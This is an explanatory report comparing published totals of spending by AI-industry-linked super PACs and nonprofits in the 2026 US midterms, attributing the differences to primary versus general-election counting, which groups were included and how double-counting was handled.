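# Why counts of AI-linked spending on the 2026 US midterms differed in October 2026

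## How AI-linked groups spend on US elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, AI-linked groups spent heavily for and against candidates for Congress. These are groups that take money from artificial intelligence companies, executives or investors, or that exist to influence AI policy. News outlets published very different totals for the spending. CNBC counted nearly $15 million in general-election races as of October 20. On October 30, Rouhandeh (2026) put pro-AI spending over the whole 2025–2026 election cycle at more than $29 million in a Newsweek analysis, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. Both counts use records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency to which committees active in federal elections report what they raise and spend.

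Two totals for AI-linked spending can both be correct even if one is about twice the other. FEC records cover many elections, committees and kinds of payment, and anyone adding up the spending has to choose which to include.

### Primaries and general elections

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most contests have a primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidate, and a general election in November, in which the primary winners face each other. States hold their primaries on different dates. In 2026, Texas voted in March, Nebraska in May and New York in late June. A group that wants to influence the next Congress may therefore spend much of its money long before November.

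AI-linked groups often have good reason to spend on primaries. Many districts lean so far towards one party that its nominee is almost certain to win the general election, so the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. In one such district, New York's 12th, in Manhattan, the Democratic congressman Jerry Nadler was retiring. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, said the Democratic primary on June 23 was likely to determine his successor. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. AI-linked groups bought advertising on both sides of that primary, and a count of general-election spending would leave all of it out.

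A single new House member has little power over national AI law. But Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might support or oppose stricter regulation. If White is right, spending in one district can also help a group by influencing candidates elsewhere.

### Super PACs and independent expenditures

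Federal law limits how much a person may give to a candidate's campaign and forbids corporations to give to one. These rules don't cover money spent to support a candidate without the candidate's involvement. In 2010 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United* lifted a separate ban on corporations and unions paying for messages that call for a candidate's election or defeat. A lower court then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that groups that only buy such messages may take contributions of any size. *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the super PAC to these two decisions.

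A super PAC is a political action committee (PAC) that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Press accounts tend to blur the difference between giving money to candidates and spending it on elections. Rouhandeh, for instance, writes of candidates who have "received" money from AI groups, but a super PAC spends the money itself, on advertisements, mailings and the like, and the candidate has no say in how.

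Such a purchase is legally called an independent expenditure. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* sets out two conditions it must meet. First, the message must expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. Words such as "vote for" or "defeat" meet this condition. Without them, the message still qualifies if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat the candidate, whatever the advertiser intended.

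Second, the buyer must not have coordinated the message with the candidate or a political party. The FEC looks at who paid, what the message contains and what contact the buyer had with the campaign. An ad fails the test if, for example, the candidate asked for it or helped decide its timing. Using the same advertising firm as the campaign is a problem only if the firm uses or passes on inside knowledge of the campaign's plans. A super PAC may generally use information the candidate has already made public.

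Suppose a fictional super PAC, Bright Harbor PAC, pays $60,000 for a television ad that ends with the words "Vote for Maria Lopez on June 9", the date of a House primary, and has no contact with the Lopez campaign. The ad must state that Bright Harbor PAC paid for it and that no candidate authorised it. If the ad first airs on May 4, the PAC must report it by the end of May 6, because the FEC requires spending of $10,000 or more to be reported within 48 hours. Close to an election, the threshold is lower and the deadline is shorter. The PAC files the report on a form called Schedule E, which records the amount, the candidate, whether the money supports or opposes that candidate, and which election it concerns.

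FEC's *Independent expenditures* explains that a committee also lists these purchases in its next regular report. The same $60,000 therefore appears twice in the raw filings, and anyone working from them has to count each ad only once. If Lopez wins the primary and Bright Harbor PAC buys another ad in October, that purchase counts toward the general election, which is a separate election even though the candidate, seat and buyer are the same. A journalist can therefore split one committee's spending into primary and general-election totals.

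### Nonprofits that need not name their donors

A super PAC must also report its donors to the FEC, but its filings do not always show where the money originally came from. If an organisation collects money and gives it to a super PAC, the filing may name only that organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

That organisation is often a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy group named after a section of the US tax code. It can spend on politics, generally without naming its donors publicly, but work for or against candidates can't be its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* says people have typically read this rule to mean that such work must stay below half of a group's spending, though the real limit could be lower.

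These nonprofits must report independent expenditures to the FEC, as super PACs do, though on a different form. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, is therefore a little too broad in writing that they need not disclose their spending. Ads that praise or criticise a politician without calling for a vote can go unreported. Transformer reports that one nonprofit, for example, ran ads saying "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call Gottheimer's office in support of AI safeguards. Since the ads did not directly tell anyone how to vote, they did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

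### The Leading the Future network

Two networks that combine these legal forms did much of the AI-linked spending. The first, a super PAC called Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large fund, spending it against candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties.

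The main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from the firm and its two founders. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI itself is not among the donors named in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. The guide names the Brockmans as individuals and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. It still refers to "OpenAI money", and journalists often treat the network as OpenAI's side of the fight.

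Leading the Future wants light regulation, written by Congress. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they back candidates committed to a national regulatory framework. According to Gage, in practice this means a single federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. The group's dispute with Bores was also about state regulation. An early ad against him argued that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a chaotic patchwork of state rules.

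### The Public First network

Two former members of the House, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First some months later as a counterweight. Its money is harder to trace because its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit rather than a super PAC.

The best-known donor is Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. It announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026) and gave the same amount again in July. In April, Transformer reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the first gift to influence federal elections. Many news reports had treated that gift as campaign money. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. In its July announcement, Anthropic described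 the restriction more broadly, saying that neither gift may be used in federal, state or local races (Anthropic 2026).

So it is misleading to call the network's election ads Anthropic-funded, as many accounts still do. In June, two months after the restriction became public, Michigan Public carried an NPR report that described Anthropic as backing super PACs in the Bores race with millions of dollars. Still, the gifts may help the network's election work indirectly by paying for public education that the nonprofit would otherwise have to fund from unrestricted donations. And if the tax rule lets a nonprofit spend just under half its money on politics, every extra dollar spent on education allows more political spending.

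People at Anthropic can donate their own money, and some have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May to Public First PAC, one of the network's super PACs. Unlike the company's money, his donation can fund campaigns for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Axios found that a few employees of Anthropic and of the software company Adobe had made gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 to another of the network's super PACs.

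However, much of the super PACs' money comes from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, a spokesperson told Good Morning America. Carson has said that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but the public has no other source for that claim.

When Anthropic announced its first gift, it listed the policies that Public First Action would support. The nonprofit wants export controls on advanced chips, rules aimed at the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and more openness from AI companies about how they manage risks. It also wants a strong federal framework for AI, which sounds similar to Leading the Future's position, but the two groups disagree about state laws. Public First Action opposes overriding them unless Congress puts stronger safeguards in their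 place, while Leading the Future objects to the laws themselves.

### Affiliates for each party

Both networks work with Democrats and Republicans. A bill on AI would almost certainly need votes from both parties, since most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. But an ad that pleases Democratic primary voters would repel Republican ones, so each network has a separate super PAC for each party.

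| Group | Network | Legal form | Candidates it backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Both parties, mainly through its affiliates |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Democrats |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Republicans |
| Public First Action | Public First | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Both parties, through its super PACs |
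| Public First PAC | Public First | Super PAC | Both parties, mainly through the two below |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | Super PAC | Democrats |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | Super PAC | Republicans |

Koltai found from FEC filings that Leading the Future mainly passes its funds to other super PACs, which then buy the ads. Public First PAC likewise passes nearly all of its money to its two sister committees. The parent group reports this money as a transfer, and the affiliate reports it as an independent expenditure when it spends it. Adding up all payments by all committees would therefore count the money twice, while a total of independent expenditures alone counts it once.

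None of the affiliates has AI in its name, and their ads seldom mention it. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns, describes a Think Big ad telling Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. The Public First network did much the same in Texas, where one super PAC advertised for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another for the Democrat Colin Allred. In the spring, the Texas Tribune (2026) had found that AI-linked super PACs with generic names were supporting at least seven candidates for Congress in the state. A notice at the end of such an ad names the committee that paid for it, but viewers have to look up the committee's donors to learn that they are AI-linked.

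## What CNBC, Newsweek and other counts reported

In July 2026, published counts of AI-linked election spending were still close. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), published July 9, put the total at $44 million or more. An NPR story on the website of WYSU (2026), an Ohio public radio station, cited $43.3 million from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. On Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of Molly White's online tracker Tech Influence Watch, spending by the two big networks added up to $45.5 million that month.

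The highest of these totals was only about 5 percent above the lowest, because all three covered much the same spending by AI-focused super PACs on races for Congress since the cycle began. By the end of October, outlets were adding up different parts of the spending and reporting totals of $8.5 million, $15 million, $29 million and $50.7 million.

### The July counts

CNBC's July analysis used FEC data and covered only the two largest groups. CNBC counted at least $44 million in spending on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June, including more than $24 million from Leading the Future and $20 million from Public First Action. CNBC used the nonprofit's name for the whole Public First network. White's page shows that the network's super PACs had reported $20.8 million in independent expenditures.

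The same CNBC article says the two groups had raised more than $200 million. That figure came from the groups, not the FEC, and does not measure how much they had spent on candidates.

White also split the spending by party and by whether it supported or opposed a candidate. Leading the Future's network had spent $9.3 million for Republicans, $7.2 million for Democrats and $8 million against Democrats. Nearly all of the $8 million must have gone into one Manhattan House primary, since CNBC reported that the group spent about that much against Alex Bores there. The Public First network had spent $15.6 million for Democrats, $4.7 million for Republicans and only $98,000 against any candidate. Most of its money for Democrats went into the same primary, where it spent about $15 million backing Bores, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

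About half of the AI-linked spending in the July counts, roughly $23 million, concerned a single candidate. Any later count that left out that candidate's primary, or one side's spending in it, would be far lower.

### General-election spending alone

CNBC's figure was $44 million in July and nearly $15 million on October 20. The July analysis covered months in which states were holding primaries, and the October figure leaves primaries out, so it isn't an update of the July total. The October figure alone doesn't show which groups CNBC included. CNBC added up only the two largest in July, but it may have included others in October, because The Intercept found much less general-election spending by those two at a slightly later date.

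That finding comes from Sledge's October 29 analysis for The Intercept, which drew on FEC records and counted primary and general-election spending separately. In the primaries, the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million. For the general election, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million by October 26 and Public First $1.1 million, according to a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First had spent nothing on general-election races until a few days earlier. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), a podcast episode released on October 30, combined the two general-election figures into a total of $8.5 million. That is about a seventh of the $59.2 million the networks spent across both stages.

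Sledge then used independent ratings of how close each race was and found that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct expenditures had gone to contested general-election races. If that means 5 percent of the $59.2 million, it comes to about $3 million. Bot Mutiny reports that 31 percent of Leading the Future's general-election money, or about $2.3 million, went to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne considered competitive. The two percentages are consistent if Public First spent most of the remaining $0.7 million or so in contested races, which is possible given its $1.1 million total.

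A general-election count was the most useful kind for seeing what the networks were doing in October, because most of the money in a whole-cycle total had gone to contests that were already over. Sledge's figures include $21.3 million on Bores, who lost in June, and that money would stay in a cycle total even if both networks had stopped spending the next day. Sledge separated primary and general-election spending and could therefore show that the networks had cut back sharply. A lack of money doesn't explain Leading the Future's cutback, since its network still reported $34 million in cash.

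A group that spends little in the autumn may have spent its money earlier, in the primaries. CNBC reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won their primaries. In a safe district, such a candidate needs little more help, so a general-election count includes almost no spending on the race, even if the group's early money helped decide it.

Also, not all general-election spending aims to change who wins. By FiftyPlusOne's measure, about $5.1 million of Leading the Future's $7.4 million went to races that weren't competitive. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal may be to gain a few friends in Congress, since a handful of members can sometimes block regulation. If so, the $7.4 million measures the network's effort to win goodwill more than its effort to win seats.

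### Spending by one side

Newsweek's headline total, from Rouhandeh, is more than $29 million in independent expenditures "this cycle", with $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. It covers only one side of the AI dispute and leaves out 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Rouhandeh said the total was probably "the tip of the iceberg".

Newsweek's phrase "this cycle" would normally include the primaries, although some of the article's figures for individual candidates make that doubtful. Newsweek didn't list the groups it classed as pro-AI or give the last day of spending it counted. The article cites third-quarter FEC filings, which run to the end of September, only for the $4.5 million that pro-AI groups spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina.

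The Graham figure is another sign that Newsweek and The Intercept were counting different groups. Bot Mutiny's summary says that Leading the Future's only spending on competitive general-election races was in support of Graham. Its spending for him would then be about $2.3 million, roughly half of Newsweek's number.

It is also unclear whether the $29 million spent "on Democrats" covers only money to help them or also includes the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent to defeat Bores, which would be more than a quarter of the total.

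Newsweek was clearer about the groups it called AI-skeptic, which had spent $21 million: $11 million supporting candidates and nearly $10 million opposing them. About $9 million of the opposition money was spent against Republicans, most heavily against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Newsweek's two totals add up to about $50 million, so quoting only the $29 million leaves out two-fifths of the spending Newsweek found.

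*AI & data centers*, from the website PaidForPolitics, also divides the money by side, but it names the committees and gives a cut-off date of November 11, a week after the election. It counts $36.0 million in FEC filings from groups favouring lighter regulation, with $27.9 million spent supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them. Think Big spent $19.7 million of the total and American Mission $16.3 million. Groups favouring stronger regulation had spent $26.8 million, with $18.9 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million from Defending Our Values PAC.

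The PaidForPolitics page shows $0 for each of the parent super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First PAC, because its totals exclude transfers to other committees. Those transfers came to $47.0 million on the lighter-regulation side and $4.3 million on the other. Including them would have more than doubled the lighter-regulation total, largely by counting the same money twice.

PaidForPolitics found that the stronger-regulation side spent only $1.4 million against candidates, while Newsweek had already found nearly $10 million from AI-skeptic groups before the election. Newsweek must therefore have counted opposition spending by groups outside the Public First network.

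A total for one side is useful to readers who want to know how hard the industry is pushing for light regulation. In the Bores primary, PaidForPolitics lists $15.0 million from one side supporting Bores, who backs state AI regulation, and $8.2 million from the other side opposing him. Together they come to $23.2 million, but only the $8.2 million measures the attempt to defeat him. If the groups supporting Bores had spent twice as much, the combined total would have grown by another $15 million with no increase in spending against him.

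Deciding who belongs on which side is difficult. CNBC reported in July that the differences between the two networks were more nuanced than being for or against regulation. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Leading the Future opposed Bores largely over an early, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act. It then supported the version that became law, after Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties.

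Not all of the industry's money went to the pro-AI side either, since Anthropic's chief executive gave to Public First PAC. Newsweek's $29 million is therefore better understood as spending in favour of one set of policies than as spending by AI companies and their leaders.

### Both sides over the whole cycle

The largest published total came from White's tracker. Stan reported on November 5, two days after the election, that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle.

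Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker's page on individual races, covers the 2025–2026 federal cycle and counts independent expenditures for and against candidates that super PACs reported to the FEC. It lists direct contributions from AI companies and executives to candidates' campaigns separately. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, for example, had $231,300 in such contributions, but no super PAC that White tracks had spent money on the race, so it appears in a different list from the races with super PAC spending.

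White also labels each purchase by election. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that American Mission spent $88,913 on June 25 to support Julia Letlow in Louisiana's Republican primary runoff for the Senate. A week later, the super PAC spent $252,901 to support Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, which White assigned to the general election. Dates alone wouldn't be enough to sort such purchases, because some states were still holding primaries after others had begun their general-election campaigns.

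The tracker still depends on White's judgement about which committees are aligned with the AI industry. The two networks alone can't account for the $79 million, because PaidForPolitics found only $62.8 million for their super PACs, even though the filings it used ran to November 11, after Stan's article appeared. White's list appears to include more groups, which would explain the extra $16 million or so. White also warns on Citation Needed that election data is messy and that the site may contain errors.

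With a total for all groups, nobody has to decide which side is the industry's. The total can also be compared with spending on the rest of the election. The Intercept cites more than $4 billion in advertising on House and Senate races, and $79 million would equal about 2 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because independent expenditures can pay for things other than advertising, but it gives a sense of proportion that a total for one network or one month can't.

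A total this broad also doesn't show how unevenly the money was spent. The average was a little over $1 million per seat, but about 29 percent of the $79 million went toward supporting or opposing Bores, with the two networks on opposite sides.

Even for that one race, Sledge's figure of $21.3 million is $1.9 million lower than the sum of PaidForPolitics' two figures, although both used FEC data and the primary had ended months before. Both counts cover the same primary and include money for and against Bores, so the gap doesn't come from counting different stages of the election or different sides.

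### The published totals compared

The table marks details as "not disclosed" where the outlet published a total without them. All the amounts are for spending on federal races.

| Count | Figure | Date | Elections | Groups | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, July | At least $44 million | Through June; published July 9 | House and Senate races to that date | Leading the Future and Public First | FEC data |
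| CNBC, October | Nearly $15 million | Through October 20 | General election | Unknown | FEC records |
| Sledge, primaries | $50.7 million | Published October 29 | Primaries | Leading the Future and Public First networks | FEC records |
| Sledge, general election | $8.5 million | Through October 26; published October 29 | General election | Leading the Future and Public First networks | FEC records |
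| Rouhandeh, pro-AI | More than $29 million | Published October 30; cut-off not disclosed | "This cycle" | Pro-AI groups, excluding 501(c)(4) nonprofits; names not disclosed | FEC filings |
| Rouhandeh, AI-skeptic | $21 million | Published October 30; cut-off not disclosed | Not disclosed | AI-skeptic groups; names not disclosed | FEC filings |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | $79 million | Published November 5 | Primaries and general election | AI-aligned super PACs that White tracks | FEC reports |
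| PaidForPolitics, lighter regulation | $36.0 million | Through November 11 | Whole cycle | Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission | FEC filings |
| PaidForPolitics, stronger regulation | $26.8 million | Through November 11 | Whole cycle | Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC | FEC filings |

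## Primary and general-election money

Calculating separate totals for primaries and the general election requires assigning each purchase to an election. One way to do this is to use the code in FEC records that the committee itself chooses on Schedule E: P2026 for a primary, G2026 for the general election, R2026 for a runoff and S2026 for a special election.

An analyst can also ignore the code and sort spending by date, for example by counting everything up to the day of a state's primary as primary money and everything after it as general-election money. This rule requires only a date and a candidate's name, so it also works for figures that don't come from FEC forms, such as the tallies of political advertising by the tracking firm AdImpact.

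### Where codes and dates disagree

The two methods agree on most purchases, but not on ads that run or are paid for close to a primary. Suppose Bright Harbor PAC, the fictional super PAC that backed Maria Lopez in a House primary on June 9, runs an ad until primary day and pays the bill on June 15. The PAC enters P2026 on Schedule E, which has room for both dates, but an analyst who sorts by payment date would count the ad as general-election spending. The opposite can happen if Lopez has no serious rival in the primary and the PAC starts advertising in late May for the November election. The PAC would then enter G2026 for an ad that counts as primary money under the calendar rule.

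Runoffs can shift larger sums. In some states, including Texas, a candidate needs a majority to win the nomination, and if nobody gets one, the top two face each other again some weeks later. Transformer's election tracker at one stage listed Texas's 19th District as heading for a runoff. Money spent between the two votes still helps to choose a nominee, but under the calendar rule it counts toward the general election unless the analyst uses the runoff date. An analyst who uses election codes instead, and adds up only the P and G entries, leaves out any spending that committees have marked R.

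Special elections are even harder to classify. Ohio held one on November 3 for the Senate seat that JD Vance had vacated, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) lists it as one. A committee could reasonably enter S2026 for ads in that race, even though it fell on general-election day. A count limited to G2026 would then miss those ads. This could matter for AI totals because, in Newsweek's count, AI-skeptic groups spent more opposing Jon Husted, the Republican in that race, than any other candidate.

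South Carolina had the most complicated calendar. Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican nomination in June and died on July 11, according to Michigan Public's *South Carolina U.S. senate runoff election will test Trump's endorsement* (2026). The governor appointed his sister, Darline Graham, to serve out the term, and the party had to choose a new nominee for November. She and Congressman Ralph Norman advanced from a special primary on August 11 to a runoff on August 25, according to Kinnard's *Darline Graham, Ralph Norman go head-to-head in South Carolina's GOP Senate runoff* (2026). Graham won the runoff. An analyst who used the June date as the start of the general election would count all spending on her as general-election money, including ads meant to help her beat another Republican.

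Election codes can also give odd results. Citation Needed lists American Mission's spending for Lindsey Graham under both the Republican primary and the general election. The super PAC had apparently begun spending on the November election, but Graham never took part in it.

White's analysis sorts the $170 million that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent on the midterms by stage and by result. White first divides the money into primary and general-election spending, then follows the money behind primary winners to see whether the same candidates won again in November. This is a good way to find out how many of the industry's candidates reached Congress, but adding up all the categories would give about $228 million because at least $57 million appears twice.

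### What a general-election count leaves out

Sledge's figures for the two networks are $50.7 million for primaries and $8.5 million for the general election, so a count of the general election alone would leave out about 86 percent of their money.

The Bores primary accounts for much of that, but the share would still be about 78 percent without the $21.3 million the networks spent on it. Disagreements over coding matter much less. Moving $3 million from one stage to the other, a large amount for a few runoffs and late bills, would change the share by only about five percentage points.

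The share of spending that went to primaries fell somewhat in the last week of the campaign. Stan, citing WIRED, put Leading the Future's final general-election spending at about $10 million, up from $7.4 million on October 26. If $50.7 million of the $62.8 million that PaidForPolitics found for both networks went to primaries, their final share was about 81 percent.

Most of the primary money went to contests whose outcome was in doubt, according to Sledge, so a general-election count leaves out much of the spending most likely to affect who sits in Congress. In Texas, for example, it would omit the roughly $747,000 that American Mission had spent on Chris Gober by late February. The Texas Tribune reported that this was nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf during the primary, which Gober won.

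The balance between the two networks changes as well. Leading the Future accounted for about 55 percent of the spending in CNBC's July analysis, but 87 percent of the general-election money in Sledge's. General-election figures alone understate Public First's role in the midterms because they omit the roughly $15 million it spent on a single primary.

Leaving out primary spending could easily produce a gap as large as the one between CNBC's nearly $15 million and Newsweek's $29 million. But this explanation assumes that Newsweek's total includes primary spending, and some figures in the Newsweek article don't fit that assumption.

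### Newsweek's coverage of the primaries

Newsweek's count included some primary money. Rouhandeh names two candidates who had more than $1 million in support from AI-skeptic groups, including Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. Axios had reported in April that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million backing Foushee in her House primary. Newsweek also found that pro-AI groups had spent $11 million on Democrats. That is more than Leading the Future had spent on general-election candidates of both parties by October 26, which suggests that some of the $11 million was primary money.

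Yet some of the largest sums from the primaries seem to be missing. According to Rouhandeh, Congressman Ritchie Torres of New York is the only Democrat to have received more than $1 million from pro-AI groups. But before the Illinois primary in March, NBC News reported that Think Big was spending more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress trying to return. Newsweek also puts all supportive spending by AI-skeptic groups at $11 million, but Public First alone spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) cited a higher figure for all his AI-focused backers.

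| Candidate | Side that gave support | Amount in other counts | Primary result | Among Newsweek's candidates with over $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | AI-skeptic | About $15 million | Lost | No |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Pro-AI | More than $1 million | Lost | No |
| Melissa Bean | Pro-AI | More than $1 million | Won | No |
| Valerie Foushee | AI-skeptic | About $1.6 million | Won | Yes |

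Newsweek may have left out candidates who lost their primaries, for instance by starting from a list of names on the November ballot. That would explain why Bores and Jackson are missing, since they were the only candidates backed by either network who had lost in CNBC's July analysis. It would not explain why Bean, who won, is also missing. The date of Bean's primary doesn't explain it either, because North Carolina also voted in March and Foushee's money is in the count.

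Newsweek may have looked mainly at sitting members of Congress, since it had scored all of them on AI policy the month before. Bores, Jackson and Bean were not in Congress, but neither was Carlos De La Cruz, the Texas Republican whom Rouhandeh names alongside Foushee.

Another possibility is that Newsweek's pro-AI total covers only money spent to support candidates, which would leave out Leading the Future's spending against Bores. Rouhandeh gives separate figures for AI-skeptic groups' spending for and against candidates but no opposition figure for pro-AI groups, and describes the pro-AI money as "spending for preferred candidates".

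Other counts strongly support this. White's tracker put Leading the Future's spending for and against Democrats at $15.2 million by July, so Newsweek's $11 million for the whole cycle can't include both kinds in full. Newsweek's overall total of just over $29 million is also too low. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracking site, put Leading the Future's spending at $26.3 million by June 22. If Newsweek had counted all of that, only about $3 million would be left for the next four months, but Leading the Future spent more than twice that on the general election.

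Leaving out opposition money would not explain why the $15 million in support for Bores is missing too. PaidForPolitics' totals suggest that Newsweek left out the Bores race altogether:

- Think Big spent $19.7 million. Without the $8.2 million spent against Bores, $11.5 million remains, close to the $11 million that Newsweek found for Democrats.
- Public First's super PACs spent $25.4 million supporting candidates. Without the $15.0 million for Bores, $10.4 million remains, close to the $11 million that Newsweek found in support from AI-skeptic groups.

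Removing one race brings PaidForPolitics' figures for both sides close to Newsweek's. These matches aren't proof, because PaidForPolitics' figures run to November 11, after Newsweek's article appeared, and Newsweek included some groups outside the two networks.

Newsweek's total may well include the money for Jackson and Bean, even though the article overlooks them. Without the at least $2 million that Think Big spent on them, its support for Democrats would come to at most $9.5 million, further from Newsweek's figure. If the total does include that money, the statement about Torres would be a simple mistake. The article has other errors, such as placing Foushee in California and calling Darline Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, "Amy".

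The most likely explanation is that Newsweek counted most of the primary money but not the money for or against Bores. This is an inference, since Newsweek did not explain how it chose candidates. If it is right, adding the Bores money would raise the pro-AI total to about $37 million and the AI-skeptic total to about $36 million. The two sides would be almost even, whereas Newsweek's figures show the pro-AI side $8 million ahead. The combined total would be about $73 million, much closer to the $79 million that White's tracker showed after the election.

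### Darline Graham's Senate race

Published figures also differ for individual candidates, most clearly for Darline Graham. Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis implies that Leading the Future had spent about $2.3 million on her general-election race by October 26. Four days later, Newsweek reported $4.5 million. After the election, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, a Fortune article that used White's tracker, gave the figure as $4,801,981 (Sataua, 2026).

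| Source | Amount supporting Graham | Date | Groups | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny, on The Intercept | About $2.3 million (implied) | Through October 26 | Leading the Future network | General election |
| Rouhandeh | $4.5 million | Published October 30 | "AI booster groups" | "This midterm cycle" |
| Sataua | $4,801,981 | Published November 4 | American Mission and Building the Future | Whole cycle |

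The $2.2 million gap between the first two figures could be partly due to the elections they cover. The Intercept's figure covers only the general election, while Newsweek's should also include the August runoff. Citation Needed at one point showed $1,194,965 from American Mission for Graham for the runoff and general election combined. This was probably around late September, when *Data Center Darline* (2026), a website run by Andrews's campaign, put a pro-AI super PAC's spending on her at more than $1.1 million. The runoff was over by then, so the group can't have spent more than about $1.2 million on it. Even if the whole amount went to the runoff, adding it to The Intercept's figure would give only $3.5 million.

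American Mission spent $374,286 supporting her brother, Lindsey Graham, and AdImpact counted about $305,000 in ads from the group during his June primary. Citation Needed lists the two Grahams separately, but someone who searched FEC data for "Graham" in South Carolina could combine them by accident. Even combined, the total would be about $3.9 million, $600,000 below Newsweek's figure.

Late spending is harder to rule out. If WIRED's figure of about $10 million is right, Leading the Future's general-election total rose by about $2.6 million between October 26 and the end of the campaign. To explain the difference from Newsweek's figure without any runoff money, American Mission would have had to spend $2.2 million of this on Graham within about four days. That is possible in a close Senate race, but it would have left very little for the network's other candidates.

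Newsweek cited third-quarter filings, which makes such a burst of spending a less likely explanation. If its figure came only from those filings, pro-AI groups had spent the $4.5 million by September 30 and added only about $300,000 in the last five weeks of the campaign. But American Mission's spending alone seems to have grown by more than that in October. Newsweek probably also used some October reports, in which case the rise from $4.5 million to $4.8 million could be spending from the final days.

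The best explanation for most of the gap is spending by a second group. Sataua attributes the $4.8 million to American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. Newsweek's "AI booster groups" could easily include both, whereas The Intercept's figure covers only Leading the Future's network. Citation Needed's earlier page also suggests another spender, because it showed $2.1 million from PACs in the race, about $530,000 more than American Mission had spent on the two Grahams together.

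If American Mission spent nothing more on Darline Graham between October 26 and Newsweek's count, other groups must have supplied at least $1 million of the $4.5 million. They could have supplied as much as $2.2 million if hardly any of American Mission's money went to the runoff.

This explanation holds only if Building the Future is outside Leading the Future's network. Stan describes both super PACs as linked to Leading the Future. If that is correct, The Intercept may have counted both, and late spending would have to explain more of the gap. Stan cites Sataua's article, but that article names only Think Big and American Mission as the network's affiliates, so Stan may have misread it.

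## Which groups were counted as AI-linked

FEC forms have no field for the industry a committee represents, so anyone adding up AI money has to decide which groups to include. Some outlets look at who funds a group, some look at the policies it supports, and others count only one or two well-known networks. Leading the Future qualifies under all of these methods, but many other groups qualify under only some.

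### Funding, policy and network membership

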